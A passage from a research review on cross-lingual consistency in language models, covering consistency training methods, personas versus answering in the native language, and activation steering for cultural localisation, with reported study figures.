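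Llama's scores fell much more. Its fit with the persona fell from 49.9% to 43.1%. Its score on the original questions fell from 69.8% to 62.0% for the eight countries in the training data, and from 62.2% to 56.7% for the others. Its replies also broke the required format more often, with the study's error rate rising from 0.028 to 0.118 without a persona and averaging 0.146 with one.

Resck and colleagues suggest two reasons. Llama adapted its answers to the language more than the other models did, so training had more to override. It also officially supports only two of the eight languages. If its answers in the other six are partly guesses, a vote among its answers gives those guesses as much weight as the more reliable answers.

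They therefore tried a softer vote, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to all four options. Each language's weight in the vote depends on how certain the model is:

weight = 1 − (entropy of the four probabilities) / log 4

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If the model gives one option 97% in Greek and the others 1% each, Greek gets a weight of about 0.88. If it gives the options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in Persian, Persian gets only 0.08. The softer version also uses a language's second choice as the rejected answer when its first choice matches the consensus, and drops questions where the top two options are nearly tied.

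This version recovered about three quarters of Llama's loss in persona fit, bringing the fit back to 48.2%. It also recovered two thirds to three quarters of the lost knowledge, and consistency didn't change significantly. It didn't make any of the models significantly more consistent than the simple vote did, so its advantage is that it loses less persona fit and knowledge. The researchers measured these losses only with all three changes combined, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

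### Direct consistency optimisation

For questions with the same right answer everywhere, voting is probably not the best training method. Liu and colleagues developed an alternative called direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which doesn't pick a winner. It combines the probabilities that the original model gives to each candidate answer in the different languages. With English and Greek, and assuming perfect translation, the targets for training are:

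new English probability ∝ (English probability) × (Greek probability)^β₁

new Greek probability ∝ (Greek probability) × (English probability)^β₂

The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. The two β values control how strongly each language follows the other.

Suppose a model has two candidate answers and gives the right one a 90% probability in English but 40% in Greek. With β₁ and β₂ both set to 1, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the right answer and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the wrong one. Scaled to sum to 1, these give the right answer a probability of about 86% in both languages. The English answer wins because the model was more certain of it. If β₁ is 0.1 and β₂ is 10, English stays at about 90% and Greek rises to almost 100%. A developer can set the values this way to protect the language in which the model is more accurate.

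The method can raise accuracy without being given any right answers, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the average entropy was 0.98 on exam questions it got wrong and 0.41 on those it got right.

Liu and colleagues used DCO to train five models on academic questions in 12 languages. The models' consistency scores rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points, compared with 0.3 to 4.2 points for majority voting. DCO also raised English accuracy for all five models, while voting lowered it for four of them.

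*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference. When the researchers trained on all available languages together, DCO raised the score by 7 to 20 points in nine combinations of model and question set, while voting raised it by at most 2.4 points. The answers that won the vote were right only 39% to 60% of the time. Three of the five researchers also helped to develop DCO, so the test is not fully independent, although the two studies agree.

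Neither study used personas, and the advantage may not carry over to them. When a model is asked for a capital city, its certainty is a reasonable sign that the answer is correct. On a question about snacks, the model may be most certain in English because its training data contains so much about American snacks, which doesn't help a user from Algeria.

### When training is worth it, and what it can erase

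Training requires access to the model's weights and parallel questions in every language, and it must be repeated for each new model. Liu and colleagues used four data-centre graphics processors, which a company can easily afford but most individual users cannot. For open questions put to a large model, the evidence so far supports starting with a persona prompt and considering training only if tests in the relevant languages still show too much inconsistency.

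Training makes more sense for a developer who runs a small open model for many users and needs fixed-format answers, as in a multilingual quiz or form. It also suits general facts, where DCO can make answers more consistent and more accurate. The training questions should resemble the real ones. Qi and colleagues found that training on short factual statements barely helped with multiple-choice exam questions. Training on multiple-choice questions about common sense helped more, but not as much as training on exam questions.

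The main danger is that the model stops following local norms when it should. Myung and colleagues argue that a model answering in a local language should follow local norms unless told otherwise, for example by a persona. But C-3PO uses training questions without a persona, and it also raises consistency when the prompt has none. A Korean speaker who asks about snacks without naming a country could therefore become less likely to get a Korean answer. Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where a persona defines the culture. A developer could enforce that limit by switching the C-3PO adapter on only for users who have stated their country.

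Resck and colleagues checked whether training favoured particular countries. American answers were overrepresented in the consensus. For Qwen, their share was 4.1 points higher there than in the untrained model's answers. But after training, no country's share of any model's answers had changed by more than 1.2 points. This suggests that training did not make the answers much more American, but it is weak evidence about local adaptation because the shares combine all eight languages. If a model gave fewer Algerian answers in Arabic and more in Greek, Algeria's share could stay the same even though Arabic speakers got fewer local answers.

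Training on general facts seems safer. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on facts that are the same everywhere, then tested it on questions that didn't name a country but whose answers differ between countries. With DCO, accuracy rose by 0.5 points in Chinese and 1.7 in Persian. The two kinds of question differ in wording and in the activations they produce, which may be why training on one hardly affected the other. The results were less clear when models wrote free-form answers to BLEnD questions. Accuracy fell more often in the local languages than in English, and the largest drop was 4.3 points, for Gemma 3 4B.

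A trainer could also use the same technique to impose one culture's answers on purpose. Resck and colleagues warn that the trainer could replace the consensus with chosen answers, and they recommend checking how often a model gives each country's answers before releasing it. That check should be done separately for each language, with and without a persona, because a combined total can hide the differences that training is most likely to erase.

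## Playing a speaker in English compared with answering in the language

People also use personas to get an English answer that resembles what the model would say in another language. An English speaker who wants advice suited to a Korean family could have the model answer in Korean and get the answer translated. Asking in English and telling the model to answer as a native Korean speaker is quicker, but it is only a substitute if the two methods give similar answers.

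### Advice on personal problems

In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026), Jinhee Won and Xinlan Emily Hu of MIT compared the two methods on 600 questions from an English-language internet forum about dealing with other people. The questions are split equally among work, friends, relationships and family. One asks how to stop a father-in-law from entering the house unannounced. Won and Hu left out questions that the forum had tagged with a country.

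The comparison covered eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 languages besides English, including Japanese and Portuguese. For native-language generation, the model answered a translated question in that language and then translated its own answer into English. For the persona, the model read the original question after a sentence such as "You are a native Korean speaker" and answered in English.

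A program counted certain kinds of words in the answers, such as those with a positive tone. GPT-4o rated the answers' style and how much practical guidance they gave, such as whether they helped the user plan a conversation or foresee its consequences. In a separate test, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach such as mediation.

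Answers written in English with the persona contained more words about helping and belonging and had a more positive tone than answers in the language itself. But they were less concrete and less attentive to the relationship, and they scored lower on all eight measures of guidance. One user asked about a boyfriend who always says "I didn't mean to" when he gets feedback. When answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him the feedback was meant to help the relationship, but when playing a Korean speaker in English, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

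Compared with asking in English without a persona, native-language generation lowered the combined guidance score by 0.54 standard deviations, and the persona lowered it by 0.98. By this measure, English without a persona is the best of the three for someone who just wants usable advice.

The averages hide large differences between models. In this table, guidance is the change from plain English in standard deviations, and confrontation is how often the model chose to confront the other person:

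| Model | Guidance, native language | Guidance, persona | Confrontation, native language | Confrontation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.23 | −0.15 | 19.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.46 | −0.51 | 29.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 | −1.30 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.75 | −1.39 | 46.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | −0.79 | −1.14 | 25.5% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.69 | −1.29 | 18.7% | 18.0% |
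| Qwen 3.6 27B | −0.57 | −1.08 | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | −0.49 | −0.96 | 30.8% | 32.0% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the persona gave about as much guidance as native-language generation. GPT-5.5's persona answers were even more attentive to the relationship on average, so the boyfriend example is not typical of that model. But the three commercial models had the largest differences between the two methods in which action they recommended. With Claude, a user could get equally practical advice from both methods, but the persona would recommend confronting someone much more often.

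Answer length, which Won and Hu did not measure, may explain part of the loss of guidance in the other models. In the two longer examples they print, the native-language answer is longer, and a longer answer has more room for a plan. The style scores also compare text written in English with text translated into English, and translation can change tone.

The choice between three actions avoids both problems, because the model only has to name one of them. Won and Hu also ran two extra conditions to find out where any difference came from. The averages over all languages and models are:

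| What the model received | Confront | Less direct route | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English question | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Question translated into the other language and back into English | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| English question with persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Question in the other language, with an instruction to answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| Question in the other language, with an instruction to answer in that language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

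Native-language generation lowered the confrontation rate by 5.3 percentage points, and the persona lowered it by 1.8. Only the native-language result differed significantly from plain English in pairwise tests. Translating the question into the other language and back did not reduce confrontation, so a loss of meaning in translation probably doesn't explain the drop. Putting the question in the other language and asking for an English answer produced about three quarters of the native-language drop. It also reduced guidance by less than full native-language generation did (0.32 standard deviations instead of 0.54). For someone who can get the question translated, this may be a better compromise than the persona.

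Whether models played a speaker in English or answered in the language itself, they recommended confrontation least often for East Asian languages, followed by Middle Eastern, Romance and Germanic ones. However, the persona's rates were 3 to 5 percentage points higher in every group. For German, Dutch and Swedish together, models recommended confrontation 34.1% of the time when answering in the language, the same as in plain English, but 37.0% of the time with the persona.

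Won and Hu checked whether the results depended on details of their method:

- **Wording of the persona.** They added "who grew up using that language" or "who currently uses that language" and repeated the test with 100 questions and two models. Guidance stayed below the native-language level on all eight measures, and confrontation stayed above it, but the sizes of the differences varied.
- **Translation of the questions.** They kept only the translations that came back into English almost unchanged, which was 56% of the total and only 23% for Japanese. Guidance remained lower with the persona in every language. The persona still chose confrontation more often in most languages, and the direction of that difference did not change in any of the 12.
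- **The judge.** Claude Sonnet 5 rated a sample of the answers again. It agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of all five differences in style and of seven of the eight differences in guidance.

These checks make it unlikely that the average result is an accident of wording or translation. They don't show which method gives better advice to a Korean family, because both judges were language models and no Korean speakers took part. Won and Hu warn that their results describe models, not language communities, and that they did not compare either method with real speakers' answers. The questions also come from an English-language forum, so even the Korean versions may describe problems in a rather American way.

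### The language of reasoning in a simulated nuclear decision

In the advice test, most of the change in the recommended action came from putting the question in another language. A model may reason in a different language from the question, and Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the effects of the question's language and the reasoning language separately. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional country, in the last round of a game against Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In the scenario with the least reason to launch, Alpha was so far ahead that it would win without launching.

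In that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then added an instruction to do all analysis in one of the two languages and tried every combination, with 30 runs of each:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

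With an English prompt and no instruction to reason, the launch rate was 40%. Telling the model to reason in English raised it to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese left it almost unchanged, at 37%.

Touchent concludes that the effect comes from the language of reasoning, not the language of the prompt. The language of reasoning clearly mattered more, but the prompt's language seems to have mattered too. When the model reasoned in Japanese, changing the prompt from English to Japanese cut launches from 37% to 7%. If the prompt's language had no effect, a difference that large would occur about 1% of the time, according to an exact test.

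The answer format put the chosen action before the written reasoning, so that reasoning may have been a justification for a choice already made. Touchent acknowledges that any hidden reasoning before the answer could have been in another language.

Japanese prompts reduced launches in at least one scenario for only four of the nine models, the three Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1. Five models launched in at least two thirds of runs in every language and scenario. In the scenario where Alpha was already winning, Gemini launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese, but in 100% of runs in French and Portuguese. Switching away from English can therefore make a model either more or less cautious.

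Touchent's experiment shows that working in Japanese can change a decision. It did not test a persona, so it doesn't show whether a model playing a "Japanese adviser" in English would decide the same way. Testing that would take only a few more runs, using the original English prompt with the persona added and no instruction about reasoning. The test would also need a Norwegian adviser as a control, since any added text might change the result, as the instruction to reason did.

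### A persona or an instruction to think in another language

In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) compared two ways of trying to recover, in English, the knowledge that models showed in another language. One was the instruction "Think in Korean and answer in English", and the other was a persona such as "an Arabic speaker", in three wordings. The questions were multiple-choice, mostly factual, and machine-translated into English from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests on subjects such as history, food and Islamic studies.

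These are the percentages of correct answers for the two main models that they tested with both methods:

| Model and original language | English question | With persona | With "think in" instruction | Original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Korean | 62.1 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Arabic | 74.7 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
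| Llama 3.1 70B, Chinese | 59.1 | 56.5 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Korean | 62.8 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arabic | 75.5 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 71.4 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 5 to 8 points higher when asked in the original language than in English. The persona closed at most a seventh of that gap, and the instruction to think in the language closed at most a sixth. Differences of a point or less are hard to tell from chance, since scores often varied by about that much between runs. Llama did better with the instruction than with the persona on all three sets, and the persona lowered its accuracy in Chinese and Korean. On the Arabic questions, Llama scored higher in English even without the persona or the instruction.

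The main problem with the persona was that it led models to change the language of their answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote 66% of its answers in Chinese when it played a Chinese speaker and 37% in Korean when it played a Korean speaker. Llama models often spelled out words from the other language in Latin letters. The small Llama 3.1 8B model's score on the Korean set fell from 54.7% to 40.4%.

However, the comparison was not quite fair, because only the non-persona prompt told the model to answer in English. When Kang and Kim left that instruction out and wrote just "Think in Korean", GPT-4o-mini answered in English only 58% of the time. Won and Hu's persona prompt did include "in English", which is a sensible addition when asking a model to play a foreign speaker in English.

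Reasoning visibly in the other language also recovered little of the missing accuracy. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was given English questions and told to "Think in Korean", it wrote hardly any of its answers in English. It scored 68.9%, compared with 67.6% without the instruction and 78.1% on the original Korean questions. For these facts, unlike for the nuclear decision, the language of the question seems to matter more than the language of the reasoning. Machine translation may explain part of the gap, since an English version can lose a name or distinction that the Korean question relied on.

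### Comparing both methods with people's survey answers

Surveys of values, unlike the advice test, let researchers compare models' answers with those of thousands of people in different countries who have already answered the same questions. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One had 36 items about moral priorities, such as loyalty and care for others. The other had 19 items from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The models answered in English or Chinese, either with no persona or as an American or Chinese person.

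The researchers standardised the ratings within each person and model, then measured how similar their patterns were, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. All 20 models were more similar to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, the average gap in similarity was 0.30 with no persona, even though the researchers compared Chinese respondents with answers to Chinese prompts. Prompting in the respondents' language instead of the other one raised similarity by 0.042, and using the matching persona raised it by 0.038. On the moral survey, the gains were 0.017 and 0.014.

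The persona and the language thus had small effects of nearly equal size, and using both gave roughly the sum of the two. They may have changed the answers to different items, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. Nationality is also an imprecise target. On the moral survey, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents, although the models' answers leaned much further towards the Americans.

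Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, covered more countries, with 63 survey items, ten models and 11 languages, each paired with one country or region. They separated three prompts that other studies often mix:

- the local language, with an instruction to reply "from the perspective of a human"
- the local language, with an instruction to reply as a person of the nationality in question
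- English, with the same instruction to reply as a person of that nationality

Stating the nationality brought the models' answers closer to those of people in the country than changing the language did. Doing both brought them no closer than stating the nationality in English. Even so, the models kept leaning towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

The two studies differ on whether using the language adds anything to a persona. Haslett and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, which both have a great deal of training text, while Rigouts Terryn and Bulté included languages with less, such as Persian and Hindi. If models understand questions less well in those languages, that could cancel out any benefit from using them. The studies also used different survey items and measures of similarity, so their results may not actually conflict. For survey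 answers in general, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's broader study gives little reason to translate the questions if the prompt already names the country.

The 2025 preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* first asked its questions in each language without specifying a perspective, and models switched between answering as people and answering as AI systems. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI doesn't need leisure. The main analyses leave out this condition. On personal questions, a study that compares a persona with a native-language baseline, such as a plain prompt in Korean, may therefore partly measure whether the model answers as a person.

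Personas have their own problems. When asked for an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on World Values Survey questions. Naming a country often changed the models' answers substantially, but not always towards those of people there.

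### Choosing a method and testing the substitute

The right method depends on whose answer the user wants. A company that plans to offer a chatbot in Korea has to test it in Korean to know what Korean users will see. Using a persona in English produced different advice in Won and Hu's study and recovered little of the missing accuracy in Kang and Kim's. Working in another language can also change which requests a model refuses.

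Someone who wants answers that reflect a particular country's habits or values has more reason to use a persona, because it can name the country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that many people have to work in English but would rather express their own values than American ones.

A persona may also be good enough for a rough ranking. In the advice test, the four language groups came out in the same order with personas as with native-language generation. But the persona results would have been misleading as estimates of how often a model recommends confrontation in each language, or of how far the languages differ from English.

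To find out whether a persona can replace native-language generation for a given task, a tester can start with perhaps 100 real questions and run these conditions several times each:

- plain English
- English with the persona, including an instruction to answer in English
- English with an irrelevant persona
- the question in the target language with an English answer
- full native-language generation

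A second set of native-language runs shows how much the answers vary by chance. The tester should also translate some questions into the target language and back, as Won and Hu did, to see whether translation alone changes the answers. If the answers are choices, the model can give them as fixed labels, which need no translation.

For a rate such as confrontation, a simple calculation shows how much of the change the persona reproduces:

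share reproduced = (plain English − persona) / (plain English − native language)

With Won and Hu's averages, the persona closed about 0.34 of the gap between the English and native-language rates: (34.1 − 32.3) / (34.1 − 28.8). A result of 1 would mean that the persona matched the native-language rate. If the English baseline for GPT-5.5 is the questions translated into another language and back, the result is (35.2 − 36.8) / (35.2 − 29.4), or about −0.28, which means the persona moved that model's recommendations away from the native-language rate. The calculation only makes sense when the native-language rate clearly differs from the English one, since dividing by a small, noisy difference can give almost any result.

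Rates can match even when the answers differ, so the tester should also compare the answers question by question. With Qwen 3.6 27B, for example, the confrontation rates of 29.0% and 30.3% could come from different questions. Suppose, hypothetically, that two sets of Korean runs agree with each other on 85 of 100 questions. Plain English answers match the Korean ones on 65 questions, and answers given in English with the persona match on 70. A perfect substitute for asking in Korean would raise agreement from 65 to 85, a gain of 20 questions, but the persona raises it by five.

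All of this tests whether the persona matches the model's own behaviour in Korean, the kind of target Manev used for Bulgarian, German and Spanish. To match Korean people, the tester also needs their answers, which could be closer to the persona's than to those the model gives in Korean. In the advice test, models recommended confrontation in 23% of cases when they worked in Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and in 28% when they played speakers of those languages. If real speakers recommended it 30% of the time, the persona would be closer.

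## Steering the model's internal representations instead

A persona can produce clichéd local answers, like the Dutch dream job among windmills and tulip fields. Steering might avoid this because it changes the model's activations instead of adding words to the prompt. In Manev's study, steering did about as well as the persona on disputed facts but hardly changed the answers about everyday customs. In Resck and colleagues' study, it conveyed little about the country. Steering worked better in studies where models wrote stories and other free text.

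### What stating a country does to stories

Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 short writing tasks, such as a story about a boy and his kite, a recipe for a local dish and an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old. Each model wrote 30 texts per task in each of five languages, once with no country mentioned and once after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Another OpenAI model turned every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar these lists were to one another. A higher score means less variety:

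| Model | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The standard errors are between 0.006 and 0.008, so GPT-4o's increase could be chance, but the other four models' increases probably aren't. Variety fell mostly in languages other than English. Adding "I live in the United States" to an English task hardly changed the score for GPT-4o or either Llama model, while adding "I live in Turkey" in Turkish raised it by 0.05 to 0.06 for the two Llamas. These changes are modest, and the researchers didn't test whether readers would notice them.

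The texts also became more stereotyped. GPT-4o compared pairs of texts and chose the one that relied more on clichés about the culture, or called a tie. It chose texts with a stated country far more often than those without one.

### Building a vector from the same sentence

Veselovsky and colleagues built a steering vector for Gemma 2 9B to get the local content without these drawbacks. They derived it by comparing the model's activations at the last token with and without the sentence, using only questions where the sentence changed the answer.

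They then added the vector at a single layer, and only while the model was writing its answer. Naming a country in the prompt, by contrast, affects every layer from the moment the model reads the name. The researchers suggest that steered texts keep more of their variety because steering is the narrower change.

A separate experiment showed which layers matter. The researchers took the last token's activation from a question that stated the country and copied it, one layer at a time, into the same question without the country. The first question labelled its options A and B, and the second labelled them 1 and 2. When they copied an early layer, the model still gave the number of the American option. When they copied a late one, it gave a letter, so it was repeating the answer to the first question. When they copied a layer between about 23 and 30 of 42, it often gave the number of the local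 option, so the activation at that depth contained the country but not a finished answer.

Steering worked in roughly the same layers, from about 19 to 28. The researchers tried strengths from −2 to 2, and negative strengths made the answers more American. The best strength was nearly always 2, the highest they tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

Steered texts were nearly as varied as those with no country stated:

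| Language | No country stated | Country stated | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 |

On average, steering increased similarity by about a quarter as much as stating the country did. For English, the steered texts scored 0.286. The paper gives two different scores for English texts with a stated country, 0.339 and 0.297, and both are higher.

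GPT-4o also compared steered texts with those that had a stated country. This table shows how often it chose each kind as the more stereotyped, and how often as the more faithful to the culture:

| Language | More stereotyped: country stated | More stereotyped: steered | More faithful: country stated | More faithful: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 12.5% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 45.6% |
| English | 40.3% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 16.4% |
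| French | 19.2% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| Russian | 15.8% | 8.9% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Turkish | 22.2% | 10.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

Steering did better in four of the five languages on each measure; the exceptions were French, where texts became more stereotyped, and Turkish, where they became less faithful. The margins of error are wide and overlap for every pair except the English stereotype scores and the Bengali faithfulness scores. Steered texts were also more stereotyped than texts with no country stated, as expected, because a text with no local content can't contain local clichés. GPT-4o chose the texts with no country stated as the more stereotyped in about 1% of comparisons or fewer.

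The sample texts show a problem that these scores may not reflect. When the researchers applied the Turkish vector and asked in English for a traditional dance, Gemma described the dabke, which it correctly placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When they asked for a local recipe, it gave a Syrian dip. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India, and the Russian vector produced a borscht that the model itself called Ukrainian. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a vector can produce answers from the right part of the world but the wrong country.

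### How far the vector carries

On questions with a correct local answer, stating the country in the prompt worked much better than steering. Averaged over the five countries, Gemma chose the local answer from two options 56% of the time when the language was its only cue, 74% with the best kind of steering vector and 89% when the prompt stated the country. With five options, one from each culture, the figures were 29%, 54% and 87%. French gained least from steering, rising from 23% to 31%, compared with 86% when the country was stated.

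The best kind of vector came from questions about first names alone. It raised the share of local answers about cities from 47% to 90%. For questions about food, drink, traditions and laws, it raised the share only from 48% to 62%, while stating the country raised it to 84%. The vector may have carried over better to cities because names and cities both depend on little more than which country is meant, whereas a custom also requires the model to recall what people do there.

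Veselovsky and colleagues also tested whether one vector could serve every language. For each language, they averaged the vectors of the other cultures and applied the result. On the Turkish questions, a mixture of French, Russian and Bangladeshi vectors raised local answers from 56% to 68%. The mixture should not have helped if the vectors held only facts about particular countries.

The mixed vectors also raised the average from 29% to 44% when there were five options. With only two options, they could have worked just by steering Gemma away from the American answer. The five-option result suggests that Gemma may have a general direction that means roughly "answer for the place this language suggests". Using it would save a developer from building a vector for each country, but it needs testing on more models and languages.

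### Building a vector from facts about a country

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built their vectors from statements about customs in 22 countries. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break an activation down into many features, such as one for olive oil and one for British politics. Only a few are active at a time. The method works as follows:

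1. Collect about 200 statements per country. Half came from an existing collection, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other half, with instructions to avoid famous facts and names that give the country away.
2. Run each statement through the model and record how strongly each feature becomes active.
3. Keep the features that give the most information about which country a statement describes.
4. Average these features for each country and subtract the average for all the other countries.
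5. Convert the result back into ordinary activations and add it at every layer, or at every fourth layer where memory is short.

The researchers illustrate this with three invented features, for rice, baseball and tea. The averages are 4.67, 0 and 1.67 for Japan, 0, 4.33 and 0 for the United States, and 0, 0 and 5 for the United Kingdom. The average of the two other countries is 0, 2.17 and 2.5, and subtracting it from Japan's gives 4.67, −2.17 and −0.83. The Japanese vector strengthens rice and weakens baseball, but slightly weakens tea too, because the British statements mention tea more. A vector built this way emphasises how a country differs from the others. That should help to bring out unusual details, but it could also make the country seem more different than it is.

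Khanuja and colleagues used the same 24 writing tasks to compare steered texts, whose prompts named no country, with unsteered texts whose prompts included a line such as "I am from Thailand". Two language models judged which text was more faithful to the culture and which contained rarer cultural details. If the judges disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie. In the best of six set-ups, which used Gemma 2 9B, steering won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. On rarity it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with a stated country worked better still, beating the stated country alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

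Steering also did better on both measures in most of the other set-ups, but the way the researchers chose its strength favoured it. For each country, they tried four strengths and used the lowest one at which the steered texts were still fluent and scored higher for culture than texts written when the prompt stated the country. They apparently made this choice on the same tasks they used for the final comparison. The prompt had one short wording, which they did not tune. Part of steering's advantage therefore comes from this selection, but probably not all of it, because the researchers chose the lowest strength that qualified rather than the highest-scoring one.

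Many of the tasks also have little to do with culture. Someone from Thailand who asks for an explanation of gravity may not want Thai references in it, but the judges rated each text on how well it represented Thai culture, so an ordinary explanation would score badly. Steering may have won some comparisons by adding cultural references that a model given the user's country had sensibly left out.

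The results also varied by country. In 25 faithfulness comparisons for each country, steering won 19 and lost 3 for Thailand, but won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt. When the country was also stated, steering with the Egyptian vector won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vector contained information about Egypt but was not enough to identify the country on its own. The same explanation would fit the Syrian dip produced with a Turkish vector.

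With this method, developers can look up what the features in a vector represent. The features most specific to Russia, for instance, were mainly about sanctions and international relations, whereas those for France and Italy included food. A developer who saw this could look for better material before using the Russian vector. The imbalance would be much harder to spot in a vector made by subtracting ordinary activations.

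### Why other studies found less

A vector's usefulness depends heavily on the text used to build it. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, the competition entry with average gains of less than half a percentage point, built its vectors from 1,000 general sentences in each language, so they represented languages more than cultures. Spain, Mexico and Ecuador shared one vector, and the vector for Arabic speakers in Algeria came from Kabyle, a Berber language.

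Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar difference within their own study. Vectors built by subtracting English questions from their translations raised the share of local answers by about 8 percentage points, while vectors built from stated countries raised it by about 16. Language seems to be a weak cue to the country in a vector, as it is in a prompt.

Steering also had little room to improve accuracy in this competition. The questions named the country, as in "What sports do men like to watch the most in Ireland?", and the team stated in its prompt that the answer was for someone living there. The system got 87% of the multiple-choice questions right. The largest gain for any one place was 1.5 points, and accuracy fell for some places.

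To check whether the language vectors had a specific effect, the team replaced them with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors had almost no effect on average, while the language vectors produced a wider range of gains and losses. The language vectors evidently affected the answers but did not reliably improve them.

The kind of persona matters as well. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with role prompts for 50 kinds of behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how well the answers showed each behaviour:

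| Kind of behaviour | Role prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Undesirable tendencies, such as flattery | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Familiar types, such as a pirate or an athlete | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change how a model speaks but cannot supply the knowledge that an identity needs. Answering as a Bulgarian takes both the right tone and knowledge of everyday facts, such as when people in Bulgaria eat dinner. The study included no nationalities, so it doesn't show which group a national persona would resemble.

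The conclusion may also be too broad. The vector for each behaviour came from five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, each combined with the same 20 questions, and was applied at one fixed layer. The vector for Marie Curie may therefore have contained little about her life. Khanuja and colleagues' vectors came from about 200 facts per country and produced rarer cultural details than stating the country did, which suggests that steering can sometimes bring out knowledge.

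Strong steering can also ruin an answer. In Bas and Novak's tests, the target behaviour increased at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. On average, steered answers scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with roughly 80 and 88 for role prompts. These averages may include strengths that no developer would choose, since the tests went up to 20. Steering doesn't always reduce quality, as GPT-4o judged Veselovsky and colleagues' steered texts more fluent than those with a stated country in all five languages.

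Developers can't easily tell in advance which vectors will work. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the desired and undesired examples were and how well the vector worked. Using more examples helped, apparently because it made the vector less noisy, so it could be applied more strongly before the answers broke down.

### Steering the language of the answer

Steering can also control which language a model writes in. This matters for personas, because GPT-4o-mini often switched to Chinese or Korean when Kang and Kim asked it in English to play a speaker of those languages. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares steering with plain instructions such as "Respond in German". It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages and asks for answers in each of the other languages too. The score combines the share of answers in the requested language with how relevant they are:

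score = 2 × (share in the right language) × (relevance) / (share in the right language + relevance)

This average is low if either part is low. A model that always writes in German but produces nonsense scores close to zero.

Each vector was the difference between average activations on ordinary text in two languages. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 84.5, compared with 67.7 for an instruction written in English. Writing the instruction in the requested language made almost no difference overall (67.3). The instructions worked worst when the requested language was English. Llama answered in English only 4% of the time when told to, and otherwise mostly kept to the language of the question.

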